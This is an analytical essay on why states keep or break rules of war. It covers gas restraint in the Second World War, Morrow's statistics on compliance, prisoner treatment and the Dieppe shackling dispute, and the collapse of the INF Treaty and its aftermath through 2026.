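The war between the United States and Japan makes it easier to distinguish fear of retaliation from the other explanations for not using gas. Many Japanese garrisons fought to the death in caves and tunnels, where heavy gas could sink and linger. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective there and that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. American troops used flamethrowers in the caves instead of gas.

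American planners had not always objected to using gas first. Their 1938 plan for war with Japan authorized gas from the outset, according to a passage by Moon quoted in Trefz's *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV*. Trefz, who blogs on military subjects, thinks this was because no enemy could yet bomb the United States. If that is right, the planners' behavior largely fits the view that fear of retaliation restrains states from using gas, but something else must have changed the policy by 1943.

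According to later accounts, planners proposed gassing Iwo Jima before the landing of February 1945, and Roosevelt refused. The small island had about 20,000 Japanese defenders and no remaining civilians, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking it. Roosevelt seems to have disliked gas personally, but he also had strategic reasons to refuse. Germany was still fighting and might have taken an American gas attack in the Pacific as permission to use its own stocks in Europe. Japan could also have used more gas against the Chinese.

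Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended the danger that it would use gas. On 29 May General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that American troops might use gas on the last pockets of Japanese resistance on the outlying islands. Marshall wanted to make the defenders too sick to fight. He thought gas no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, but recognized that public opinion would be a difficulty. In the United States, the army tested gas against caves and bunkers. Admiral William Leahy, President Harry Truman's chief of staff, pointed to Roosevelt's public promise not to use gas first. Japan surrendered in August before Truman had decided whether to use it.

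Marshall's timing suggests that fear of retaliation had mattered, since he raised the idea three weeks after Germany could no longer retaliate. Leahy's answer suggests that the promise mattered too. But the United States could have used gas with little fear of retaliation for only about three months, and for much of that time it lacked large gas supplies in the right place. Its restraint after Germany's surrender is therefore weaker evidence for the moral prohibition than it first appears. We would know more if the invasion of Japan planned for November had gone ahead.

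Most ordinary soldiers accepted the use of gas, but only in retaliation, as Roosevelt's policy required. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a declassified survey of a representative sample of enlisted US soldiers in Hawaii in 1944. Up to 91% supported using gas against Japan, but only 24% favoured using it first, while 67% favoured using it only in retaliation. These answers fit a promise not to use gas first better than an absolute taboo, which should have led far more soldiers to reject gas altogether. Most opposed using it first even though Japan had already used gas in China.

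These men stood to gain a good deal from any weapon that made landings easier, so 24% is fairly low. They may also have been repeating their president's policy, or thinking of what Japanese gas would do to them. The survey gives some support to the last possibility, because soldiers who had gone through tear gas in training were less willing to use gas.

In the Second World War, governments hesitated to use gas even while they burned cities. The historian Marion Girard Dorsey examines how Britain, Canada and the United States approached the use of gas in *Holding Their Breath* (2023). In a review for EuropeNow, Richard Overy, also a historian, writes that she finds a general abhorrence of gas alongside a willingness to justify it if the need was great enough. In his summary, leaders sometimes cited the law, but other motives held them back. He contrasts their scruples about gas with the killing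 of 80,000 Japanese in a single night of bombing Tokyo. He also points out that fear of retaliation in kind did not stop anyone from bombing cities, so it cannot fully explain why they held back from using gas.

Overy guesses that Britain and the United States worried about world opinion but might have used gas anyway if they had thought it necessary. That is about as much support as this case gives reputation theory. A British officer argued from the value of keeping pledges in 1940, and an American admiral cited a pledge in 1945, but no one had to choose between a pledge and national survival. Overy also complains that Dorsey's book leaves out what the Axis governments were thinking, so we cannot learn from it whether they reasoned the same way.

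### False alarms and the end of the war

In the simple version of the missile game, a state retaliates as soon as it sees the other cheat. If armies had followed this rule, they would have started a gas war within weeks, because they kept seeing what looked like cheating. During the invasion of Poland in September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, and several Germans died or suffered burns. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. The German foreign ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, but General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped it.

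In the summer of 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. The German military leadership decided that it lacked objective evidence and conceded only that the Soviets might have dropped a single bomb. Later, at Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him, although his men would have suffered if the message had been a trick.

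Legro's theory explains these incidents best. Reciprocity gives both sides a reason to avoid a gas war, but a commander can't use it to judge whether a particular gas cloud is an accident. Armies that disliked gas looked for innocent explanations, whereas Churchill took advantage of a stray bombing raid on London. Dorsey gives a similar account of the Allies, who would retaliate only if they had solid evidence that an enemy was using gas as approved policy.

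This tolerance preserved the ban, but a state could have exploited it by using a little gas at a time. Japan's use of gas in China suggests that such a state might have avoided retaliation. A large attack on troops who had their own gas would have been harder to excuse.

Germany should have feared retaliation least in the last weeks of the war, when Hitler had little left to lose. In February 1945 the high command ordered its gas stocks moved rather than destroyed, to avoid giving the Allies a pretext, and gave them priority for the remaining transport. After an accident at a depot in April contaminated the surrounding area, the high command suggested telling the Allies where the stocks were. Hitler refused, but Germany still launched no gas attack. One history suggests that he may have ordered gas attacks that his subordinates did not carry out.

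The missile game helps a little to explain why Germany held back even near defeat. With the payoffs used earlier and a prompt reply to any violation, restraint is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.5. The Allies had gas ready, so a period might be about a week. Even a regime with a 40% chance of collapsing each week would have a discount factor of about 0.6, which is high enough. But Hitler was hardly making such calculations in his last days. His officers had more reason to, because many of them expected to outlive him and answer to the Allies.

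### How the ban worked without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol needed no inspectors largely because it did not restrict what states could own. An army could break it only by using gas, and the victims would know. They sometimes misjudged a small incident, but no government could have waged a gas war in secret. The rule was also simple because it prohibited all use of gas, so governments did not have to agree on how much was too much. With bombing, people could argue about whether a bomb had been meant for a factory or for the houses beside it.

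The protocol also let states keep gas shells and bombs, so a violator could expect the other side to retaliate within days. *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (Meselson 1990) notes that only a few of the roughly 200 wars since 1918 had involved gas, and that several of the best-known cases were attacks on people who had no gas weapons.

A ban on making or storing gas would have been much harder to keep without inspectors than the ban on using it. Germany produced thousands of tons of nerve agent during the war, and the Allies did not find out until they captured it.

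## Prisoners of war and the wider laws of war

The ban on gas is one of many laws of war. Others, chiefly in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1929 and 1949, protect prisoners, the wounded, civilians and cultural sites. Armies have kept some of these rules far better than others, often in the same war against the same enemy. Comparing how well they kept each rule is a way to check whether reciprocity restrains armies in general or whether gas was a special case.

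The political scientist James Morrow made the most thorough check in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and a later book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). A draft of the book, presented in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), gives the details, though its figures may differ slightly from the published ones.

### What a treaty tells an enemy

As in the missile game, two armies may keep taking prisoners or keep killing them, depending on what each expects the other to do. Morrow argues that treaties help determine which happens by setting out, before a war, what each side should do and what counts as a violation that the other can answer. A government that ratifies a treaty tells possible enemies that it intends to fight by those rules, while a refusal to ratify warns them that it may not. Japan signed the 1929 convention on prisoners of war but did not ratify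 it, and later treated its prisoners terribly. Such treaties work only if governments also prefer a limited war to an unlimited one.

Individual soldiers face a similar problem. In Morrow's model of the battlefield, a soldier does better if he and his enemy both follow the rules than if both break them, but he does worst if he alone follows them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a soldier gets 0 for accepting a genuine surrender and −3 for accepting a fake one. If he shoots, he gets −1 either way, because he dislikes it or fears a court martial. He should accept the surrender unless he thinks the chance of a trick is above one in three. In the Pacific, Japanese soldiers sometimes showed a white flag to lure Americans into the open. Americans began to ignore white flags and stopped taking prisoners, which gave the Japanese less reason to surrender honestly.

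### Scoring ninety years of wars

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo 2006) describes the data behind Morrow's tests. The data cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and Jo split each war into pairs of enemies and scored each side separately, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is a separate case from Germany's treatment of French prisoners. They scored conduct on nine subjects: chemical and biological weapons, ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners, civilians, and declarations of war. Morrow analyses declarations separately because a state can hardly reciprocate one.

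Each side's violations were scored from 1 to 4 for seriousness and from 1 to 4 for frequency, and the two scores were multiplied. Morrow then grouped the results into four levels. Armies complied fully in 41% of the cases for which he had evidence. In another 32% they committed only minor violations or a few major ones. Major violations were common in 21%, and in the remaining 6% the army ignored the rule altogether.

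Nobody has a complete list of the atrocities in these wars, so each score sums up a side's conduct over a whole war. The scores can show that two enemies both behaved badly, but not which was responding to the other.

### How closely enemies match

In 54% of cases, the two enemies complied at the same level, and in only 7% were they more than one level apart. If their conduct had been unrelated, one would expect about 33% to match and 22% to be more than one level apart.

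Ratification seems to affect how strongly each side responds to the other, though it makes little apparent difference to how often armies comply fully. They did so in 42% of cases when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, and in 39% when at least one had not. In the statistical companion to the book, Morrow (2016) estimates that when one side's score worsens by a point on the 16-point scale, its enemy's worsens by about a third of a point, or by about two-thirds when both have ratified. A second method gives a less precise estimate, with the response anywhere from about a quarter stronger to more than twice as strong.

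So joint ratification makes each side's conduct depend more on the other's, which can make matters worse once restraint fails. The evidence that it prevents violations is weaker. On gas, ceasefires, bombing and conduct at sea, neither side committed any violation in 57% of the pairs where both had ratified, against 37% where neither had. However, no treaty on bombing came into force, so bombing accounts for 80 of the 119 pairs in the second group. Without bombing, that group's share rises to 62%, though only 39 pairs remain. In a fuller analysis that allows for differences between the rules, Morrow still finds that joint ratification deters violations, but he doesn't consider the effect strong.

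Morrow also finds that democracies show more restraint when they have ratified a treaty, even if the enemy has not. Other governments do so only when both sides have ratified. Reciprocity cannot explain why democracies restrain themselves against an enemy that has not ratified. Morrow suggests that their leaders may fear punishment at home for breaking a public commitment, or that democracies may take legal obligations more seriously.

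In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book, Chilton doubts that ratification will be as informative in future wars. Nearly every country has now joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, many of them decades ago. If ratification works by revealing what a government intends, pressing reluctant governments to ratify makes ratification a less useful signal of intent.

Morrow estimates that once one side had first violated a rule, there was about a five in six chance that the other would commit a violation within five days. Victims of a battlefield atrocity often know about it at once, so it is detected far sooner than a secret missile programme. But the second violation may not have been a response to the first, since both may have happened in the same battle.

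### Other reasons why enemies might behave alike

This doubt applies to all the matching. Two enemies might behave alike because the war is especially bitter, or because they are fighting in a jungle where neither can feed its prisoners. They would then have similar scores even if neither was responding to what the other did.

Enemies' conduct still matches after Morrow accounts for the influences he can measure, including the rate of battle deaths, the balance of power, who started the war, who lost it, and whether each side was a democracy. If each side responds to the other, a simple comparison exaggerates both responses. Morrow therefore also replaces each side's actual conduct with a prediction based on other facts about it, and checks whether the enemy's conduct still follows the prediction. It does in all twelve versions of the test. This helps answer the objection about shared traits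 only if the facts behind the prediction are unrelated to those traits, and Morrow had few suitable facts.

Another of his results is probably a better answer, although he uses it for a different purpose. He took the part of each army's conduct that his model could not explain and compared it across rules. An army that behaved worse than the model predicted under one rule tended to do so under others, but its enemy did not tend to behave worse than predicted under those other rules. Only five of the 28 comparisons between enemies showed a detectable link, when chance would produce about three, and two of the five ran in the wrong direction.

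One side's treatment of civilians generally does not resemble the other's treatment of prisoners, as it should if bitter wars simply made both armies brutal. Morrow concludes that armies usually respond to a violation by breaking the same rule, so one rule can fail without the others failing. This evidence considerably weakens the objection that shared conditions, rather than reciprocity, make enemies behave alike, though a condition that affects only one rule, such as a shortage of food for prisoners, could still do so.

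### Who can break each rule

The table lists the rules from best kept to worst, in Morrow's order after he allows for other influences. The score is the sum of the two enemies' levels of compliance, so 2 means both complied fully and 8 means both ignored the rule.

| Rule | Who can easily break it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Governments and high commands | 2.5 |
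| Ceasefires | Local commanders | 3.3 |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 3.6 |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots and their commanders | 3.4 |
| Cultural property | Ordinary soldiers | 4.2 |
| The wounded | Ordinary soldiers | 4.2 |
| Prisoners of war | Ordinary soldiers | 4.6 |
| Civilians | Ordinary soldiers | 5.1 |

Morrow explains the order by how easily individuals can break each rule. A private cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it to him, but anyone with a rifle can kill a prisoner, even against orders. The enemy then has to guess whether the killing was policy, and may respond to a crime by a few men by making it policy to kill prisoners. Civilians fare even worse because they usually can't retaliate.

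Part of the gap comes from how Morrow handled missing evidence. Where the sources had no information, he assumed that an army had not used gas but had killed a few prisoners, wounded men and civilians. The order stayed the same, though, when he left out the cases that relied on assumptions about prisoners, the wounded and civilians. Bombing ranks fourth, ahead of several rules with well-established treaties, which is more awkward for his theory.

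Most of the worst cases also result from state policy rather than from soldiers acting on their own. Morrow attributes half of the cases with violations to individuals and half to state policy, but the violations were state policy in 57 of the 61 cases where an army ignored a rule altogether. Indiscipline still helps explain why armies so rarely keep the rules on prisoners perfectly.

Enemies responded about as strongly to violations by individual soldiers as to those ordered by governments. That may be sensible, because a response can push a government to discipline its troops, whereas a government that orders violations has probably already accepted that the enemy will respond.

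### Western and Soviet prisoners in German hands

Germany treated prisoners very differently on its two main fronts in the Second World War. According to figures Chilton takes from Morrow's book, about 100,000 Western prisoners (4%) died in German camps, while more than 3 million Soviet prisoners (57%) died.

Morrow's explanation is that Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, whereas the Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention. Britain and its allies also held German prisoners, whom they could retaliate against if Germany mistreated theirs. This accounts well for what happened in the West. Nazi ideology alone would not have spared Jewish soldiers, yet most of those captured from the British and American armies survived, at a time when Germany was murdering Jewish civilians and shooting Jewish prisoners from the Soviet army.

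Reciprocity explains much less about the deaths of Soviet prisoners. Morrow dates the first German violation to 22 June 1941, the day of the invasion, when Germany had no Soviet conduct to respond to. He lists it among the early violations that his statistical model did not predict. The German high command had already ordered its troops to shoot captured political officers. German planners meant to feed the army from Soviet land and expected millions of people there to starve. In July the Soviet government offered to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did the same, and Germany refused.

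The Soviet Union was also in a weak position to threaten retaliation. It held few German prisoners in 1941, and Stalin treated Soviet soldiers who surrendered as traitors, so Germany had little reason to expect him to do much to protect them. About 2 million Soviet prisoners had died by early 1942, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. The death rate fell later, when Germany wanted prisoners as workers.

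Ideology and war aims therefore seem to have motivated Germany's conduct, and the Soviet threat of retaliation was too weak to restrain it much. The two motives are hard to separate because the plan to seize and colonise Soviet land depended on contempt for the people who lived there. German prisoners also died in Soviet camps in very large numbers, so a table scoring each side's conduct would make this look like a case of reciprocity, even though Germany had decided how to behave before the fighting began.

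### The shackling dispute of 1942 and 1943

Reciprocity had helped protect Western prisoners, but in October 1942 it began to work against them. On 19 August, Allied troops, most of them Canadian, had raided the French port of Dieppe. Legion Magazine's *The Battle of Bowmanville* recounts that their plan called for tying prisoners' hands where possible to stop them from destroying documents. The raid failed, and the Germans took 1,946 Canadians prisoner. They also found the order to tie prisoners' hands, and protested.

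In early October, British commandos raided the Channel Island of Sark and tied up an officer and four soldiers. According to Time's *Men in Manacles*, Berlin called this inhumane and said it would answer in kind, while Britain denied breaking any rule. On 8 October Germany began to tie up prisoners from Dieppe. Berlin radio put their number at 2,500, according to Papers Past's *Lawless Action*.

Some Canadians had hoped that Germany would stop shackling prisoners once Britain threatened to do the same. When it did not, an Ottawa correspondent wrote that the demand for reprisals was universal, in a report kept by the National Library of New Zealand. Canada prepared to shackle 107 German officers and 1,269 men unless Germany freed its prisoners' hands by noon on 10 October, according to a cutting in the IBCC Digital Archive's *British prisoners in chains* (1942). Germany did not give way, and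 Britain and Canada shackled their prisoners. The 1929 convention prohibited reprisals against prisoners, so both sides were now violating it to punish each other's violations.

The Allies backed down first. Vance (1995), in *Men in Manacles*, finds that Canada eventually persuaded Britain to stop, and Malpass (2016) places the British side of the crisis between October and December 1942. Germany kept its order in force into 1943, but its guards enforced it less and less. Some left the right number of manacles in each room without putting them on anyone, according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*. A history quoted in the ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* credits constant efforts by the Red Cross with ending the dispute.

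Britain's threat to respond did not deter Germany from tying up prisoners, and tying up German prisoners in response did not make it stop. In the missile game, a country that goes back to complying while its rival still cheats gets the worst payoff. Britain, however, lost very little by untying German prisoners first, because tying them up had not got its own men untied. Both sides had also limited their retaliation to tying prisoners up, without cutting rations or refusing to accept surrenders, so they could end the dispute by untying them.

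## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how reciprocity works when cheating is hard to detect. A secret missile programme takes much longer to discover than the killing of prisoners, and the government that discovers one still has to convince its allies and develop a response. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987 and destroyed a whole class of weapons under it. It ended in August 2019, after Washington and Moscow had accused each other of violations for years.

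### What the treaty banned

The treaty grew out of a 1979 NATO decision, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Soviet Union was deploying new missiles that could reach Western Europe. NATO agreed to accept new American missiles there and to support talks on limiting both sides' missiles.

The treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. It had no end date, and its supreme-interests clause required six months' notice of withdrawal.

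The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave the two countries three years to destroy the missiles and their launchers. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

Inspectors first checked each side's declared stocks, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the bases had closed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. For 13 years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray some of the larger containers, because part of a permitted intercontinental missile closely resembled part of a banned one. The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, after which each side had to rely on satellites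 and other intelligence.

### How Russia tested the 9M729

Within a few years Russian officials openly questioned the treaty. In 2005 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, sounded out his American counterpart about a possible Russian withdrawal, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. Russia complained that the treaty bound only the United States and the former Soviet republics, while China and other countries much nearer to Russia could build the missiles it banned. In 2007 Washington and Moscow jointly invited the rest of the world to join the ban, without success.

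Russia stayed in the treaty, but by then it had probably begun developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. The director of national intelligence gave reporters the American account in November 2018 (Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). The treaty allowed a country to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. By this account, in tests that began in the late 2000s, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, land-based missile with a banned range.

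Inspections ended in 2001, but they might not have detected Russia's 9M729 cruise missile even if they had continued. Inspectors visited declared sites, and the factory they monitored at Votkinsk made ballistic missiles. A different firm, Novator, designed the 9M729.

Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while Russia secretly built its own force. If so, the secrecy is some evidence that Russia was concerned about reciprocity. Russia could have left lawfully with six months' notice, but then the United States could also have built the missiles the treaty banned. A government that expected no response would have had little reason to disguise its tests.

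### Accusations on both sides

American officials began raising the 9M729 missile privately with Russia in 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation. Russia denied it and asked for more information, which Coats took as an attempt to find out how the Americans knew. In late 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission for such disputes, but the meeting made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

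For years Washington would not say which missile it meant. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, a White House official, named it on 29 November 2017. According to Coats, Russia admitted that the missile existed only after Ford named it, and then said that its range was legal. In December the United States imposed sanctions on Novator and announced research on its own missile of a banned type. The treaty allowed such research as long as nobody tested a missile.

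Russia had three accusations of its own, which The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) lists.

| Russia's accusation | Washington's answer |
|---|---|
| The Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | The launchers hold only interceptors and lack the equipment to fire Tomahawks |
| Target missiles in American missile-defence tests have banned ranges | The treaty allows such boosters for research |
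| Armed drones are ground-launched cruise missiles | Drones are aircraft that return and land |

Russia's complaint about drones is stronger than it sounds, because the treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift, which covers armed drones. But its negotiators were hardly thinking of drones in 1987, and Russia was developing its own. The launchers were a more serious problem because Russia could not see what was inside them. None of these complaints affects whether the 9M729 was legal.

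Evidence from the war in Ukraine now supports the American account. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against his country. An unnamed senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since August, and one reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Coats's explanation seems more likely than the alternative, that Russia extended the missile's range after the treaty ended.

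### From ultimatum to expiry

President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw the United States from the treaty. On 4 December his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to full compliance. On 23 January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the 9M729's launch canister and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies did not attend, because no one can determine a missile's range by looking at its canister.

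On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's obligations the same day and called the move a mirror response. The treaty ended on 2 August.

Sixteen days later the United States launched a Tomahawk from the ground on an island off California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The test used an Mk-41 launcher, the type Russia had complained about. The Pentagon said the launchers in Romania were set up differently. The test made Russia's complaint look much more reasonable, though it did not prove that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks without modification. Under the treaty, one such test would have made every launcher of the same type count as a cruise missile launcher.

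### The moratorium

In 2019 Putin offered a substitute for the treaty, under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American-made ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer, arguing that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Because Russia maintained that the 9M729's range was legal, its offer did not cover the missile that had caused the dispute. In October 2020 Putin said he was willing to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO did not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in Europe, and proposed that each side inspect the other's disputed sites.

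The version Russia proposed in December 2021, as it massed troops near Ukraine, was much less even-handed. As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, it would have barred both countries from deploying the missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other's national territory. The United States would have had to keep its missiles out of Europe, while Russia could have kept the 9M729 in western Russia, from which it can reach Berlin but not the United States.

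The United States brought a launcher to Denmark for an exercise in 2023. In April 2024 it sent its new Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawk missiles, to the Philippines and left it there. In July it announced that it would station Typhon in Germany from 2026. In November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said that events were moving towards the "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and Asia, according to TASS, the state news agency. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reports that the ministry also complained that NATO had never declared a moratorium in return. Under the moratorium's 2019 terms, Russia had a fair case in Asia, where Typhon was already in place,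 but in Europe it was responding to a plan. Russia may have hoped to stop the German deployment, since Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium* quotes Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, on having to "cool down overheated heads" in NATO capitals. At the end of 2025, Russia stationed the Oreshnik in Belarus.

### Missiles in Germany and Norway in 2026

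In May 2026 the Trump administration effectively shelved the plan to station Typhon in Germany. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, complained that this reopened a gap in his country's defences (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*). Politico then reported that the Pentagon expected to cancel the Tomahawks partly because officials feared Russian retaliation. The United States was also short of missiles after firing thousands of Tomahawks and Patriots in its war with Iran, according to iFeng's account of the Politico report (*惊人的反转！美国被曝因担忧俄方反应，将取消美德重要合作*, 2026).

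If fear of Russia did influence the decision, reciprocity restrained the United States for a while without a treaty. But relations between Washington and Berlin were bad, and the shortage alone might have been enough to explain the decision. The restraint did not last. In July Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would buy Tomahawks and Typhon launchers and station them itself, as Reuters reported in *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Putin's 2019 offer referred to American-made missiles, whoever owned them, so Russia will presumably see little difference between German and American ownership.

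Germany is also developing long-range missiles with other European countries. A revived treaty between the United States and Russia would not limit these missiles, just as the original did not limit China's.

The next dispute was over a launcher in Norway. American media reported that the United States had delivered a system there in August that could fire Tomahawks. In September the Russian foreign ministry said that such deployments had "reset to zero" the conditions for talks, and that the sites would become targets in a war (Reuters' *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway* (2026)). The Norwegian military told the news agency NTB that the launcher had been in the country for a couple of hours during an exercise, to show how quickly allies could fly one in (NTB's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*).

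A few hours in Norway is an unusual deployment, but Russia can reasonably worry about a launcher that can arrive so quickly. The two governments no longer have an agreed definition of deployment or a commission where they can argue about it.

### How long the response took

Coats dates the first tests to the late 2000s, and press reports put them in 2008. The United States confronted Russia about five years later and suspended the treaty after nearly six more. Faster detection would therefore have removed less than half of the delay between the first tests and the suspension. During those last six years, the United States already believed Russia was violating the treaty and was trying to persuade it to comply again.

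How much Russia gained from the delay depends on the date from which the delay is counted. A missile in testing gives its owner little military advantage. In March 2017 an American general told Congress that Russia had deployed the 9M729, and it had probably done so a few months earlier. The suspension did not by itself reduce Russia's advantage, since the United States had no such missiles to deploy. The United States did not keep one abroad until April 2024.

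The table applies the missile game's formula and original payoffs to each way of counting. Each cell shows the lag and the lowest discount factor at which a government would rather comply than cheat.

| Start of the lag | Until the US suspension of 2019 | Until Typhon reached the Philippines in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First tests, about 2008 | 11 years, 0.94 | 16 years, 0.96 |
| First deployment, about the end of 2016 | 2 years, 0.71 | 7 years, 0.91 |

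A government with the effective discount factor of 0.86 from the earlier example would comply if it expected a response two years after deployment and would cheat in the other three cases.

Even the longest of these lags may be an underestimate, because the launcher in the Philippines threatens China far more than Russia, and by late 2026 no American launcher had stayed in Europe.

However, the payoff of 5 for cheating is probably too high for what Russia gained. The treaty had never limited missiles on ships and aircraft, and both countries had plenty of those. Coats thought Russia wanted the 9M729 because it was fairly cheap and hard to destroy. Russia therefore risked the treaty for a modest advantage, which suggests that it did not value the treaty much or did not expect a strong response.

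### Was the suspension meant to save the treaty?

Under the Vienna Convention, a suspension for material breach is supposed to be reversible, and the 60-day ultimatum gave Russia a chance to return to compliance. Coats said in November 2018 that the United States could still go forward with the treaty if Russia verifiably eliminated all the missiles (McBride 2018, *U.S. Plans to Leave Russian Nuclear Deal, but Is Still Consulting Allies*). The United States had spent more than five years on diplomacy before it set a deadline.

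The order of events suggests that Trump meant to leave. He announced his decision more than six weeks before the ultimatum. Coats went to Brussels in late November to explain the decision to allies, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). European governments, Germany's in particular, had reportedly asked for more time, and the 60-day ultimatum gave them some. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on the same day it suspended the treaty. It could still have cancelled the notice if Russia had complied, but in March 2019 the Pentagon was already saying it would test a missile in August.

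To meet the ultimatum, Russia would also have had to admit to five years of false denials and destroy several battalions' worth of missiles within two months. The officials who drafted it can hardly have expected Russia to do so. Some officials may really have been trying to save the treaty through the diplomacy of 2013 to 2017, but by December 2018 the suspension was mainly a step towards leaving it.

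### China's part in the American decision

China was not a party to the treaty and built many missiles of the kind it banned. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. Trump mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal. The day after the treaty ended, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put new missiles in Asia, preferably within months.

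Reciprocity cannot restrain a government that prefers the punishment to mutual restraint, as with British bombing in 1940. Suppose that, in the missile game, China's missiles had cut the value to the United States of mutual compliance with Russia from 3 to 0.5. The United States would then have preferred an arms race, which is worth 1, and no Russian concession could have saved the treaty.

American preferences had probably not moved that far. The Obama administration stayed in the treaty after 2014, when China already had a large missile force, and the United States could threaten Chinese targets from ships and aircraft. But China gave Washington a reason not to try very hard to keep the treaty, and Russia's breach gave it lawful grounds to leave and a way to win its allies' support. Russia had also complained, a decade earlier, that the treaty did not bind its neighbours, so neither country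 may have valued the treaty enough to give up much for it.

### Who lost trust

When Trump announced his decision to leave the treaty in October 2018, several European governments publicly regretted it, and for a few weeks the United States seemed likely to take much of the blame. After the United States shared more of its evidence, NATO's foreign ministers declared on 4 December that Russia had violated the treaty. In August 2019, NATO said that Russia bore sole responsibility for the treaty's end.

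Russia's denials therefore delayed the damage to its reputation among NATO members as a group until about ten years after the first tests. These governments also depended on American protection and had good reason not to quarrel with Washington in public. In December 2018 Russia asked the United Nations General Assembly to support preserving the treaty and lost by 46 votes to 43. Another 78 states, nearly half of those taking part, abstained rather than choose between the two accounts.

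Later dealings are better evidence than the statements. In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, for five years. The American government thus went on relying on another arms treaty with the same partner, although Downs and Jones would expect the breach of a security agreement to damage trust widely. However, New START provided for inspections, so the United States did not have to take Russia's word that it was complying.

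NATO's refusal of Russia's proposed moratorium shows the loss of trust most clearly. Russia was making a promise about much the same missiles as the treaty had covered, with no inspections at first. Interests also played a part, because accepting would have left Russia with missiles in place and the United States without any. French President Emmanuel Macron said the offer should at least be discussed. In 2021 NATO members prepared a statement opposing land-based nuclear missiles in Europe (Gould (2021), in *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe*), which left room for conventional ones.

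In January 2022 the United States proposed letting Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawk missiles at the launch sites in Romania and Poland, if Americans could inspect two Russian missile bases of their choice. The proposal fits the finding in research on alliances that unreliable partners tended to get stricter terms. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the invasion accounts for far more of any later loss of trust in Moscow than the 9M729 missile does.

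European diplomats were ready in November 2026 to discuss limits on missile deployments with Russia, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

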